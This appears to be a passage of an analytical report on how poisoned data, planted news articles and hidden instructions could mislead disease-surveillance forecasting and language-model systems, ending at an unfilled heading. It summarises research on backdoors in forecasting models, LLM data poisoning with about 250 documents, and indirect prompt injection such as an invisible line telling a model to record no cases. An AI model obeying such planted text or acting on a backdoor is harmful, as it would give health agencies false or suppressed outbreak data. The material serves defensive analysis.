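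Anyone can work out by hand the best way to poison the data behind a growth rate. A neural network may have millions of internal numbers, all of which can shift when the data change, so researchers usually estimate the effect by training a stand-in model. Research on poisoning forecasting models goes back at least to 2016, when Alfeld, Zhu and Barford published a paper on autoregressive models, which predict a series from its own recent values. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), which covers the poisoning of models that predict numbers, cites that paper.

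A small amount of false data can measurably change a model's predictions. In a medical prediction task, Müller and colleagues added false records amounting to 2% of the data, and the mean squared error rose to 150% of its earlier value. Because this measure squares each error, the typical error grew by about 22%. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) examined attacks that aim to change the answer for one chosen image. It found that they succeeded easily when the attacker controlled 1% of the training data, which would be about one week in two years of weekly counts. With smaller shares, success depended much more on which image the attacker had chosen.

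### Backdoors in forecasting models

A backdoor must not change ordinary forecasts, so it requires more than one false count. Suppose somebody edits a hospital's past admissions data so that a slight rise, fall, rise and fall over four weeks is always followed by seven weeks of decline. A model trained on these data may learn that the pattern predicts a decline. If it does, it will forecast normally until somebody puts the same pattern into the latest data, and then forecast a decline even if the epidemic is growing.

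In *BACKTIME*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) built backdoors of this kind into three neural networks that forecast many related series at once. They used traffic counts from California highways, weather records, and measurements from electricity transformers. The models used 12 time steps to predict the next 12. The researchers inserted a four-step trigger followed by a seven-step false pattern at 3% of the time steps, in 30% of the series. They limited the trigger to 0.2 standard deviations and the false pattern to 0.4.

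The table gives average errors over the three models, in each dataset's own units. The last two columns show how far the forecasts were from the attacker's chosen pattern, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

| Data | Error on clean data, normal model | Error on clean data, poisoned model | Distance from attacker's pattern, normal model | Distance from attacker's pattern, poisoned model with trigger |
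|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (PEMS03) | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 17.52 |
| Traffic (PEMS04) | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 26.17 |
| Traffic (PEMS08) | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 15.49 |
| Transformers (ETTm1) | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.41 |

In the first traffic dataset, the poisoned models followed the attacker's pattern when the trigger was present about as closely as they followed real traffic when it was absent. A team that tested them only on clean data would have seen the error rise by less than 6%. In three datasets, the poisoned models were more accurate on clean data than the normal ones. Poisoning is unlikely to improve forecasts, so the training runs probably also varied for other reasons.

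The normal models received no trigger, so part of the gap between the last two columns may come from the altered input rather than the poisoning. In four of the five datasets, a random wobble used as the trigger achieved at least three quarters of the reduction in distance that the designed trigger did. Repeating the link between a trigger and a false pattern therefore seems to have mattered more than the trigger's design.

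The 3% figure understates how much of the data changed, because each insertion covered 11 time steps. The edits could affect up to a third of the time steps in the chosen series, or about a tenth of all values, and somewhat less where insertions overlapped. Two anomaly-detection programs still scored only about 0.50 to 0.65 at finding the edits, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The attack still worked when the researchers halved the number of insertions.

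This attack required the false pattern to begin immediately after the trigger, at the same moment in every affected series. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Beyond Immediate Activation* with a trigger that also encodes a delay, which can differ between series. In disease surveillance, a forecast might show a false decline in one city next week and in another city three weeks later. The researchers used the same traffic and weather data, a similar transformer dataset, and the same shares of 3% and 30%.

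On the weather data, one version of the new attack produced forecasts that were 3.48 from the attacker's pattern on average, compared with 23.22 for the older method. However, its error on clean data was much worse, at 15.63 compared with 10.69 for the older method. Another version reached 3.68 with a clean error of 10.81, almost the same as the older method's. The improvement was smaller on traffic data, where the distance in the first dataset fell from 22.04 to 17.21. The test favoured the new attack because each series had its own delay, and the older method can only use one delay for all of them. The main comparison has no unpoisoned model, so it doesn't show how much either attack damaged ordinary forecasts. An anomaly detector again did no better than chance.

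Both attacks assume that the attacker can freely edit the training data but knows nothing about the model later trained on it. *Beyond Immediate Activation* compares this to an organisation training a private model on a public or purchased dataset. The 2026 attack supports only one false pattern per training run and transfers poorly between different kinds of data, as its paper acknowledges.

### Changing the input instead

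Input manipulation requires access only to the latest figures, not the training data. In most experiments, however, the attacker knows the full model and can calculate which small changes will change the forecast most.

Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, attacked minute-by-minute forecasts of household electricity use by altering fewer than 10% of the time steps. At the moments they attacked, they reported up to 2.42 times the prediction error caused by an earlier attack that ignored timing. In other settings, the advantage over the earlier attack was as small as 8%.

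The choice of when to attack makes the result harder to interpret. The paper says the attack strikes when the model is most confident, but it actually strikes when the model's range of likely values is unusually wide, which normally indicates uncertainty. Many of these moments were peaks in demand, which may be hard to forecast even with correct data. The results tables don't give the error for the same moments without tampering, so it is unclear how much of the 2.42 error the attack caused.

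An earlier study is easier to apply to disease forecasts, because the attacker never alters the series being forecast. In *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) took a model that predicted ten electricity series together and tried to distort its forecast for one by altering the others. Altering one of the other nine raised the forecast loss, a measure of error, by 20%. Altering five raised it by 102% with one method and by about 214% with another. On traffic data, with two target series, altering one or three of the others with the first method slightly improved the forecast, and the loss doubled only when all eight were altered. A model that forecasts influenza in a city using data from the surrounding counties could have a similar weakness, which checks on the city's own hospitals would not reveal.

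Poisoning was much more effective when the attacker knew the model. When the same researchers designed their changes on a model that handles one series at a time and used them against the ten-series model, the loss rose from 0.288 to 0.322. Changes designed for the ten-series model raised it to 0.390, an increase about three times as large.

Most of these datasets are very large by public health standards, but Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024) used only about 1,400 daily electricity readings in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*. After they hardened the model, its error was 72% lower than under attack, which means the error under attack was about 3.6 times the hardened level. A short series doesn't seem to protect a model against input manipulation.

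### Experiments on genetic sequences

The experiments closest to disease surveillance used genetic sequences. In the Pangolin experiment from the survey by Chang and colleagues, small changes to coronavirus genomes made Pangolin assign them to the wrong group. *Vulnerability of pangolin SARS-CoV-2 lineage assignment to adversarial attack* (Meiseles, Motro and colleagues, 2023) reports success rates of 98% to 100% for ordinary groups. The attack almost never worked against variants of concern, the groups that health agencies watch most closely, because Pangolin identified those without machine learning.

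One of the alternatives, UShER, places each new genome on a family tree of known ones. According to *SARS-CoV-2 lineage assignments using phylogenetic placement/UShER* (2024), it is also the better method for assigning groups in general. An agency could therefore use UShER to avoid the attack without giving up accuracy.

Some of the same researchers had earlier trained a neural network to recognise *Staphylococcus* bacteria that resist the antibiotic methicillin. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Deep Learning Models in Analyzing Next Generation Sequencing Data* (2020), they report that the network was 93.8% accurate on unaltered genetic profiles but highly susceptible to several attacks. A second network, built to tell natural profiles from synthetic ones, was 92.3% accurate on generic synthetic profiles but gave no effective protection against the attacks. They conclude that a bioterrorist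 could use such attacks to fake or hide an epidemic. That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment, which tested the researchers' own model and not a hospital's procedures for confirming a resistant infection.

Ordinary sequencing mistakes can have similar effects. *Benchmarking Machine Learning Robustness in Covid-19 Genome Sequence Classification* (2022) notes that a misread letter can look like a new variant. *Assessment of Inter-Laboratory Differences in SARS-CoV-2 Consensus Genome Assemblies*, a study of Australian public health laboratories, explains that an unclear letter at an important position can make either of Pangolin's main methods assign a genome to the wrong group. Poor data can therefore still cause errors in UShER, even though it resists the attack. *SUP* repeatedly sampled versions of each genome consistent with the uncertainty in the sequencing, and found that the machine-learning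 method was overconfident.

All the deliberate attacks on sequences were input manipulation. The closest thing to poisoning has been accidental errors in the databases that biologists use for reference and training. In *Toward a "Poisoner's Handbook" for Biological Databases*, Dumitras and Pop describe a gut bacterium that a major US database assigned to the wrong class in about 2012 or 2013. Other databases copied the mistake, and scientists at conferences remarked on how common the class seemed in human stool. The error was corrected before it affected published results, but one government website still listed the old classification in April 2026.

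In another example from Dumitras and Pop, DNA from *Mycoplasma* bacteria had contaminated human genome sequences. Many diagnostic tests remove human DNA before they look for a pathogen, so a test that relied on the contaminated sequences might remove the *Mycoplasma* DNA it was supposed to find. Dumitras and Pop say the threat is "not hypothetical". Their examples show that false data can get past quality control and spread, but these errors were accidental. They write that it is unknown whether a database would detect a deliberately altered sequence.

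### From traffic sensors to case counts

Both backdoor papers mention epidemics as an application of forecasting, but neither includes a test of its attack on epidemic data. Chang and colleagues list no poisoning experiment in epidemiology either. How far the results apply to case counts is therefore a matter of judgement, and the answer is different for attacks that simply shift a forecast than for backdoors.

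Length is the most obvious difference. The shortest traffic dataset has 16,992 time steps, recorded every five minutes over 59 days. A weekly series of that length would cover more than 300 years. In the first traffic dataset, 3% meant roughly 470 insertions in the training portion, so the models had many chances to learn the trigger. Five years of weekly counts for one county contain only 260 values, so 3% would mean about eight insertions. At 11 weeks each, they would alter about a third of the county's data and still provide very few examples of the trigger.

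Many surveillance models are trained on data from many places. Five years of data from 3,000 counties contain 780,000 weekly counts, enough for an attacker to repeat a trigger thousands of times. This would require altering records from many counties, so the attacker would more likely be someone with access to a central database than someone at a single hospital.

A short series helps an attacker in one way, because each count has more influence on the forecast. One false figure was enough to distort the four-week growth rate. Rare events raise a similar problem. Chang and colleagues warn that when data are very unbalanced, a few altered records can disproportionately affect the groups with the fewest examples. If a training set contains two past outbreaks of a disease, deleting one removes half of the outbreak examples the model can learn from.

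Noise in case counts makes a small false change harder to see, but it can also make a trigger harder for the model to detect. Attackers have less room to alter counts in small populations. If changes are limited to 0.2 standard deviations, an attacker can alter the count by up to 40 cases in a city where weekly cases have a standard deviation of 200. In a rural county where the standard deviation is 2, the limit is 0.4 of a case, which is too small to record in a database that stores only whole cases.

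Backfill, the later revision of reported figures, makes poisoning harder in a way that doesn't arise with traffic sensors. If a hospital resends its figures, the correct numbers may replace the false ones, including any trigger the attacker planted, before the model is next retrained. To prevent this, the attacker would have to alter the hospital's own records or change the database again after every update. By contrast, an attacker who manipulates the model's input only needs the false figures to last until the agency makes its forecast.

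The effect of poisoning also depends on the type of model. The backdoor experiments used large neural networks, which are flexible enough to learn a rule about a wobble in the data. A mechanistic model of susceptible, infected and recovered people fits only a few numbers, too few to encode such a rule. False counts could still make it underestimate how fast the disease spreads, just as they skewed the estimate from the program that fitted a growth rate.

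The access assumed in the backdoor papers is unrealistic for an outsider who attacks an agency's own database. It is more plausible for an attacker who controls a website that collects official figures and offers them to forecasters in a convenient format. Such an attacker could change years of counts without touching any agency's computers. A forecaster could detect the changes by comparing the download with the official series, if the agency still publishes it.

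## Can planted text mislead systems that read the news?

An outsider can plant false information without access to a health agency's database if the agency's programs read the open web. Event-based surveillance depends on reading such public sources. WHO (2025) describes EIOS, its system for scanning them, as a complement to formal channels such as laboratories and hospitals.

Agencies have good reasons to accept the risk. EIOS picked up 80% of the events that 28 African countries notified to WHO, and half of the events appeared there before the official notification (Alzahrani, Alshammari and Kostkova, *Interdisciplinary human-centric architectural framework for One Health surveillance, early warning, and response*, 2026). Etien Luc Koua of WHO's African office credits epidemic intelligence with cutting detection time from seven days to two (ICT&health, *How data and AI help detect and fight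 Ebola outbreaks*, 2026). More countries will soon rely on such systems. ECDC's multilingual platform, Epi+, is due to start operating in nine pilot countries in 2027 (ECDC, *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform*, 2026).

### From an article to an alert

Most of these systems follow similar steps. *EpiGator* (2026), a research system that tracks outbreaks worldwide, filters news articles by keyword, uses a classifier to discard irrelevant ones, groups articles about the same event and writes reports with the help of language models. The table traces an invented article about 30 cholera cases in a port town through these steps.

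| Step | What the system or its staff do | How a false article could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A program downloads new pages from chosen sites and searches | Its author gets it onto a site that the program already reads |
| Filtering | Keywords and a classifier remove recipes, market prices and football "fever" | It uses the normal vocabulary of an outbreak report |
| Extraction | A model records cholera, the town, the date and 30 cases | It supplies whatever disease, place and number the author chose |
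| Grouping | A program gathers articles about the same outbreak | It appears on several sites, so the outbreak looks widely reported |
| Alert | A program compares the result with what is normal for the place | It pushes the count over the threshold |
| Verification | Staff phone the local health office | It costs them time, or gets through if the official they reach has read the same article |

The filter sorts articles by topic and cannot check whether a reported outbreak happened. A carefully written hoax may pass more easily than a true but vague post about "everyone on our street being sick".

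The extraction step has the best accuracy figures. *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (Consoli, Coletti and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that processes WHO's Disease Outbreak News every night. Three language models each extract the disease, country, date, cases and deaths, and the system records the majority answer. If the models extract 15, 17 and 15 cases, it records 15. The researchers compared the system's answers with experts' annotations of 171 reports. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of extracted answers that are right with the share of correct answers that the system finds. A perfect score is 1.

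| Item extracted | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Country | 0.962 |
| Date | 0.869 |
| Disease | 0.851 |
| Number of confirmed cases | 0.658 |

The system was weakest at extracting the number of cases, which matters most to an alarm based on case counts. About 79% of the counts it extracted were right, and it found only about 59% of the counts experts had marked. These models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

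The vote, like an ensemble of forecasts, can't correct a false figure in the source that all the models read. Because two of the three models were built on Mistral, a backdoor in that base model could also, in principle, control the majority. Planted text is unlikely in this dataset because WHO writes and checks the reports, but the risk is greater when the same method is applied to ordinary news.

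Tests of outbreak detectors suggest how little false text might be enough to mislead them. *AI-driven early infectious disease detection in Dutch primary care* describes a program that looks for unusual groups of consultations in general practitioners' notes. Researchers added 30 invented consultations with symptoms like those of West Nile virus. The program flagged 29 and put 27 of them in a single cluster of 33. It found no distinct clusters in a month without a known outbreak. This is a good result for a detector, but it also shows that 30 invented records can produce a convincing outbreak. An attacker would need access to medical records to repeat this, but only accounts to plant false reports on social media.

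Invented posts are also easy to produce. For *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics*, researchers generated posts about conjunctivitis, an eye infection, from templates and word lists. They had language models estimate the probability, size and location of an outbreak from these posts and from real ones. The study tested classification, so it doesn't show whether a model could recognize an invented post.

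### One rumour, many copies

Analysts naturally take an outbreak more seriously when several sources report it. That is sensible only if the sources found out separately.

Suppose staff put the chance of a cholera outbreak in the port town at 1% before they read anything, and that a news report is five times as likely to appear if the outbreak is real as if it is not. One report raises the probability to about 5%. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 and raise it to about 56%. But if the second and third sites copied the first, the probability stays at about 5% because the copies add no evidence. A program that only counts articles will treat both cases the same way.

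One rumour can look like several reports even when nobody intends to deceive. Newspapers reprint agency stories, websites translate them, and users repost them without the source. Grouping articles by event stops the program from recording each copy as a separate outbreak, but if it then ranks events by the number of articles, the copies still move the rumour up the list. An attacker can get the same effect by publishing slightly different versions on several sites, which a simple search for identical text would miss.

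Official reports can cause a similar problem when they repeat earlier figures. Consoli and colleagues compared the yearly MERS cases their system extracted for Saudi Arabia with WHO's confirmed totals, and the two matched only loosely. They suspect that reports from 2013, when the disease was new, included unconfirmed cases. The system may also have counted some cases more than once, because successive reports on an outbreak often repeat its running total.

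Wikipedia is an example of a source whose independence is hard to judge. *Development and testing of a public health emergency intelligence analysis system* reports a correlation of 0.93 between case counts extracted from Wikipedia's article on the 2014 Ebola epidemic and the real data. Wikipedia is cheap and convenient to use, but its editors normally take their figures from official reports, so the correlation mostly reflects copying. Anyone can also edit the page, and a program that downloads it while it contains a false figure would record that figure, even if another editor corrected it within the hour.

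### Bots and invented outbreaks

At least one organised group has already invented an outbreak. In December 2014, a few months after the first Ebola cases in the United States, a network of Twitter accounts falsely reported Ebola in Atlanta. Adrian Chen described the hoax in *The Agency* (2015), an article for the New York Times Magazine, and linked it to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that paid people to post under false names. The accounts used the same hashtag and posted a staged video that showed medical workers in protective suits and a truck with the Atlanta airport's logo.

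The posts and the video looked like independent evidence but came from the same people. A system that counted posts by place and topic could well have raised an alert for Atlanta, although Chen didn't investigate whether any surveillance system did. A call to the city's hospitals would have quickly exposed the hoax.

Most research on bots and health looks at arguments about vaccines, not reports of illness. *Weaponized Health Communication* (Broniatowski, Jamison and colleagues, 2018) examined tweets from 2014 to 2017 and found that Russian trolls and sophisticated bots posted about vaccination more often than average users. The trolls argued on both sides. Posts from either side could mislead a program that counts posts about measles, since an argument about the vaccine may contain the same keywords as a report of an outbreak.

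*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) found that bots on Twitter sped up true and false stories equally, and that false stories spread further because people were more likely to share them. Removing every automated account would therefore leave much of the problem in place. Both studies predate language models that could write fluent posts cheaply, so they probably understate what a small group could do now.

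### Google Flu Trends

A rumour can distort surveillance even if the system never reads it, because worried people change what they do. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, is the best-known example of a signal that went wrong without an attacker. It used the number of people searching for certain terms to estimate what share of doctor visits in the United States were for influenza-like illness. Google chose the terms by testing 50 million candidates against the CDC's past figures. The estimates were available almost immediately, whereas the CDC's took a week or two.

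Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of the 2009 influenza pandemic. After Google revised it, the system began to overestimate flu, and in the winter of 2012–13 its estimate reached more than double CDC's figure. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues found in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that it had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. A simple projection from three-week-old CDC data would have been more accurate. Combining the search data with CDC's data worked better than using either alone, so the searches contained useful information.

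People still disagree about what caused the overestimates. Google's engineers blamed heavy news coverage, which led healthy people to search for influenza. This could explain a sudden peak in a bad winter, but is a poor explanation for almost two years of overestimates, many of them in weeks when influenza was hardly in the news.

Lazer and colleagues put more weight on Google's changes to its own search engine. In 2011, it began to suggest related searches, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes could have produced more searches about influenza even if no more people were ill. Lazer and colleagues also criticised the original method. With 50 million terms and only 1,152 data points, some terms were bound to match the influenza season by chance, and the developers had to remove searches about high school basketball. Google never published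 the full list of terms, so outsiders couldn't settle the argument. It stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

If news coverage was even part of the cause, an attacker would not have needed to fake any searches. A frightening false story could have led thousands of real people to search, and a bot filter would not have flagged their searches because they came from real computers in a natural pattern.

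### False text in a language model's training data

False text can reach a language model through its training data (data poisoning) or through the articles it later reads (input manipulation). Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* and warn that hospital staff may mistake a fault from training for an attack on the running system.

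Alber and colleagues published the most cited medical experiment on data poisoning, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, in January 2025. They replaced some of the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models, with medical misinformation that another model had written. They then trained their own models on the result. In one test they replaced 1 million of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. This took about 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

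Harmful answers increased by 4.8%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. The effect is modest, but ordinary medical benchmarks did not detect it, because the poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones. The team also showed how an attacker might get the articles into a training set. NYU Langone, where several of the researchers work, explains that false text can be hidden in a web page's code, where visitors don't see it but a program collecting training data will copy it.

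Alber and colleagues also built a screen for the models' answers. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The program picks out the medical claims in an answer and flags those that the graph doesn't support. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages and had an F1 score of 85.7%. Together these imply that about 80% of the flagged passages really were harmful. (*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives 81.3%, which doesn't quite fit the other two figures.)

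The screen suits general medical knowledge much better than outbreak news. It could reject a claim that antibiotics cure measles, because that contradicts established facts, but it could not reject a claim that 40 people in Leeds caught measles last week, because no database of established facts contains such recent cases. A screen that rejected every unfamiliar claim would also reject the first report of a new disease.

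### How many poisoned documents does it take?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers needed about the same number of poisoned samples for every model size tested. The result above suggests instead that they must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish whenever a rare trigger appeared.

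About 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, though they made up about 0.00016% of the largest training set. The smaller models had seen far less clean text, but that did not make them noticeably easier to poison. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further for a particular task. The largest model tested is small by current standards, so applying the result to leading models requires some extrapolation.

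Souly and colleagues used a rare trigger that nothing in the clean data contradicted, so a few hundred poisoned examples could teach a model what it meant. The other experiment used false claims about vaccines, which many true claims contradict, so the share of false text may matter more there. By that reasoning, a disease that nobody has written about should be the easiest subject to poison, because the attacker's text would be the only text about it.

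Fine-tuning is probably the more realistic target for an attack on disease surveillance, because the training sets are small and specialised. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to produce biased answers when a trigger phrase appeared. *The Digital Health Perspectives*, a July 2026 report from the Joint Research Centre, describes models fine-tuned to extract outbreak details from EIOS data. An attacker who planted an article in that data would still need someone to label it wrongly, because training on a correct label would not introduce an error.

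A ready-made model may already be poisoned when an agency downloads it. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that clinical researchers often share trained models because training is expensive. Further training may not remove a hidden fault. Goh and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which backdoors survived all the main methods used to make models safe. An attacker can also alter a model without changing its training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) directly changed about 1% of a model's internal numbers. The model then repeated false medical claims while performing as well as before on other tasks.

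### False text that a model reads while it works

Publishing a false article today is much easier than influencing a model that a company trained last year. Several tests have used invented diseases to study the effect of false articles, because a model can't have learned anything true about them.

In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, posted fake papers online about bixonimania, an eye condition she had made up. Popular chatbots soon described it to users as real. The papers contained jokes that a careful reader would have noticed. They may have reached the chatbots through web search or training data, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

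Omar and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Multi-model assurance analysis*. They wrote 300 short patient histories, each with one invented detail such as a disease, a symptom or a laboratory test, and gave them to six language models. The models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Adding an instruction to use only validated information reduced the average from 66% to 44%. Newer models may be more careful, but a system that looks for new diseases still can't reject a report just because the disease is unknown to it.

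There are also signs of this outside experiments. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports that chatbots cited an outlet under EU sanctions. The story is about the war in Ukraine, not disease, but there is no obvious reason why a chatbot that accepts a dubious outlet on one subject would reject it on another.

An attacker can put hidden instructions in an article as well as false claims. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, a model that reads the page follows the instructions as if they came from its user. Goh and colleagues cite experiments in which instructions hidden in web pages and emails took control of programs built on language models. In disease surveillance, an attacker might add an invisible line to a news article instructing the model to record no cases.

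Hidden instructions could do more damage when a model reads many reports together. The Joint Research Centre's nightly system gives its models one report at a time, so a hidden instruction would normally affect only one row of the table. Newer prototypes combine many sources. *ARIES* (2026) uses several cooperating language-model programs to analyse outbreaks in real time, and the Joint Research Centre has tried retrieving relevant reports and having a model summarise them. Hidden instructions in one source could change what the model writes about all the others.

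### What this would mean for outbreak detection

None of these experiments attacked an outbreak detection system, so any conclusion about one has to come from how such systems work.

Here too, raising a false alarm looks easier than hiding a real outbreak. A few copies of one false article might be enough to trigger an alarm, and the attacker doesn't need to know which model the agency uses.

To hide a real outbreak, the attacker would have to suppress honest articles that other people wrote. The attacker can put a hidden instruction only on a page they control, so it could suppress other reports only if the system reads them together with that page. A backdoor would need a trigger that honest articles are likely to contain, such as the name of a town, because local journalists won't include a strange phrase in their stories. The attacker would then have to teach the model to treat articles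 with that name as irrelevant. Souly and colleagues tested a rare trigger, but poisoned documents that used a town's name would have to compete with everything else written about the town. The attacker would also have to plan this before the model was trained, perhaps a year or more before the outbreak.

The gibberish backdoor would be more of a nuisance than a deception. An extraction program needs a disease, a country, a date and a number, so it would probably fail visibly if it received random words. If a poisoned model returned 3 cases instead of 30, the error would be much harder to notice.

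### What human reviewers can catch

The Joint Research Centre is cautious about its own tools. In August 2026, it reported that AI can bring together scattered information about outbreaks faster than manual review, but that human oversight remains essential before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance. Its *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) calls the research exploratory. The Centre's July report lists hallucinations, in which a model makes up information, and the spread of medical misinformation among the main problems. It concludes that people must keep ultimate responsibility.

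Human review uses up some of the time the models save. In a small Japanese trial, Ishikane and colleagues had five reviewers extract information from mpox papers, with and without a language model's summary. According to *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, the task took 27.5 minutes on average with the model and 34.5 without it. With only 20 evaluations, the difference could have been due to chance. Ishikane and colleagues reported perfect accuracy, but Challener and O'Horo (2026), in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, object that the reviewers only had to find basic details already in the papers' abstracts, and no quantities. The trial therefore provides little evidence about case counts, on which the Joint Research Centre's models performed worst.

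A reviewer who only compares the table with the article will notice if the model wrote 300 instead of 30, but will approve a false article if the model copied it correctly. To catch a false article, someone has to contact a person who would know about the outbreak independently of the article.

The second check takes longer, and an attacker can make staff repeat it many times. If each call takes 20 minutes, 50 invented stories would take almost 17 hours of staff time. The eight people who screen reports at South Korea's disease control agency would each lose about two hours, during which real reports would have to wait.

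## Can a real outbreak be told from bad data?

Agencies that count cases are as short of staff time as those that monitor news reports. They have to decide whether a sudden rise in cases is an outbreak, a backlog of reports or an attack on the data, and whether a fall is a real decline or a loss of reports. Deleting a real rise as an error delays the response, and mistaking a backlog for an outbreak may send tests and nurses to the wrong county.

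### Why simple alerts fail at scale

*Alerting Systems are Incompatible with Modern Public Health Data Monitoring* (Joshi, 2024) reports that most monitoring systems work much like the eight-week alarm described earlier. If the threshold is three standard deviations and the data follow a bell curve, about 0.27% of ordinary values trigger an alert. That is about one false alarm a year for a single daily series, but 13,500 a day for a system that monitors 5 million data points daily.

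Even with a more accurate program, most alarms would be false because faults are rare. Suppose an agency receives 5,000,000 data points a day, of which 50 contain real faults. If its program detects 90% of the faults and raises a false alarm for only 0.1% of the correct points, it will flag 45 real faults and about 5,000 correct points each day.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty points | 45 | 5 | 50 |
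| Correct points | 5,000 | 4,994,950 | 4,999,950 |

Only 45 of the 5,045 alerts, or 0.9%, are real. Checking the day's alerts at one minute each would take 84 hours. Perfect detection would barely help, since 50 real alerts among 5,050 is still under 1%. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000.

The Delphi group, where Joshi worked, ran into this problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Flagging 1% of its data would have produced more than 10,000 alerts to inspect. The group tried cutting the rate to 0.01%, but many streams had only a few hundred past values, too few to show what a one-in-10,000 value looks like. A single rule for setting thresholds also missed important events in streams that it didn't suit. Tuning hundreds of signals by hand was tedious, and Delphi switched the alerts off.

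Government agencies have had the same trouble with less data. Coletta and Zhou, who both worked at CDC, wrote in *What Can You Really Do with 35,000 Statistical Alerts a Week Anyways?* (2019) that the US syndromic surveillance system generated about 35,000 alerts a week and that local staff frequently ignored them altogether.

England has the best figures on how few alarms matter, because its surveillance staff recorded a decision on each one. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019) examined 67,505 alarms from August 2013 to October 2015. Epidemiologists judged about one in 1,000, or roughly 68 alarms, to be of public health importance and decided to keep watching another six in 1,000.

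Lake and colleagues then trained a program to predict the epidemiologists' decisions. The best version picked out only 51.5% of the important alarms. It also used the scores that staff had given each alarm during their assessment, so people had already done some of the work. Such a program might help an analyst decide what to read first, but it would be a poor replacement for the analyst.

### From thresholds to a ranked list

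Delphi's solution was to rank data points from most to least unusual instead of deciding which ones deserve an alert. Reviewers start at the top and stop when they run out of time or the points are no longer interesting. The group built this system in three stages.

*Computationally Assisted Quality Control for Public Health Data Streams* (Joshi, Mazaitis and colleagues, 2023) describes the first, FlaSH, which distinguishes several kinds of unusual value. Some are impossible, such as a negative number of new cases, which can appear when a state lowers its running total. Others are extreme for the whole series, or only for that day of the week. Values that break the recent trend, such as a low count after a week of steady increases, are the hardest for people to notice. FlaSH ranks points by how badly they break that trend.

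To score a point, FlaSH first replaces the impossible and extreme values in the stream's history and corrects for weekly patterns. It then predicts the new value from the previous seven days and calculates how surprising the actual value is. Suppose it predicts 20 cases in a county of 100,000 people and 30 arrive. If 20 were the right expectation, the chance of a count below 30 would be about 98%, so 30 looks high. But the prediction may often be wrong by this much. FlaSH therefore compares the 98% with the same figure for past days in all the state's counties and calculates

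*score = |2p − 1|*

where *p* is the share of past figures below the new one. If 90% were lower, the score is 0.80. If 99% were lower, it is 0.98. An unusually low count, with only 1% of past figures below it, also scores 0.98. The score measures surprise and contains no information about the cause, so an outbreak, a backlog and a planted record can all reach the top of the list.

Joshi and colleagues asked 13 Delphi members to mark which points in five COVID-19 case streams deserved investigation. FlaSH agreed with the majority about 80% of the time, which was as good as or better than the alternatives. Several of the deep learning programs could not finish training within a day. FlaSH was especially good at finding points that the reviewers said they would probably have missed. But the test measured agreement with experts, and nobody established which points were real errors.

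FlaSH entered daily use in February 2023, but the volume of data caused another difficulty. In a stream with 300 past values, a new value more extreme than all of them gets the highest possible score. Across hundreds of thousands of streams, thousands of points tie for that score. Joshi, Townes and colleagues (2024) report in *Outlier Ranking in Large-Scale Public Health Streams* that existing methods left 14,000 to 20,000 points tied at the top each day.

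Their new method, Outshines, breaks the ties by comparing each point's deviation from its prediction with recent deviations elsewhere. It sorts regions into 369 groups, such as the counties of one state. For each group, it takes each day's largest deviation over up to 28 days, which gives as many as 10,332 recent extremes for one indicator, such as hospital admissions. A new point ranks at the top only if it stands out among these extremes. If predictions for some data streams are regularly poor, the comparison already includes their errors, so another error of the same size ranks lower.

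In the summer of 2023, Outshines cut the number of tied points from about 14,000 a day to 21. Reviewers looked at the top 20 to 25 and found notable ones 9.1 times faster than volunteers who searched the data by hand. A week-long comparison better isolates the effect of the ranking. Experts first reviewed ten random points from those tied under an older ranking method, then the top ten from Outshines, and found four times as many worth investigating among the Outshines points.

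The ranking favours large places because it multiplies each deviation, measured against the place's usual spread, by the logarithm of the place's population. A county of 10,000 people therefore needs a deviation about twice as large as the whole country's to get the same score. Health departments had told Delphi they feared small regions would be overlooked, and their fear is partly justified.

### What the reviewers do, and how fast

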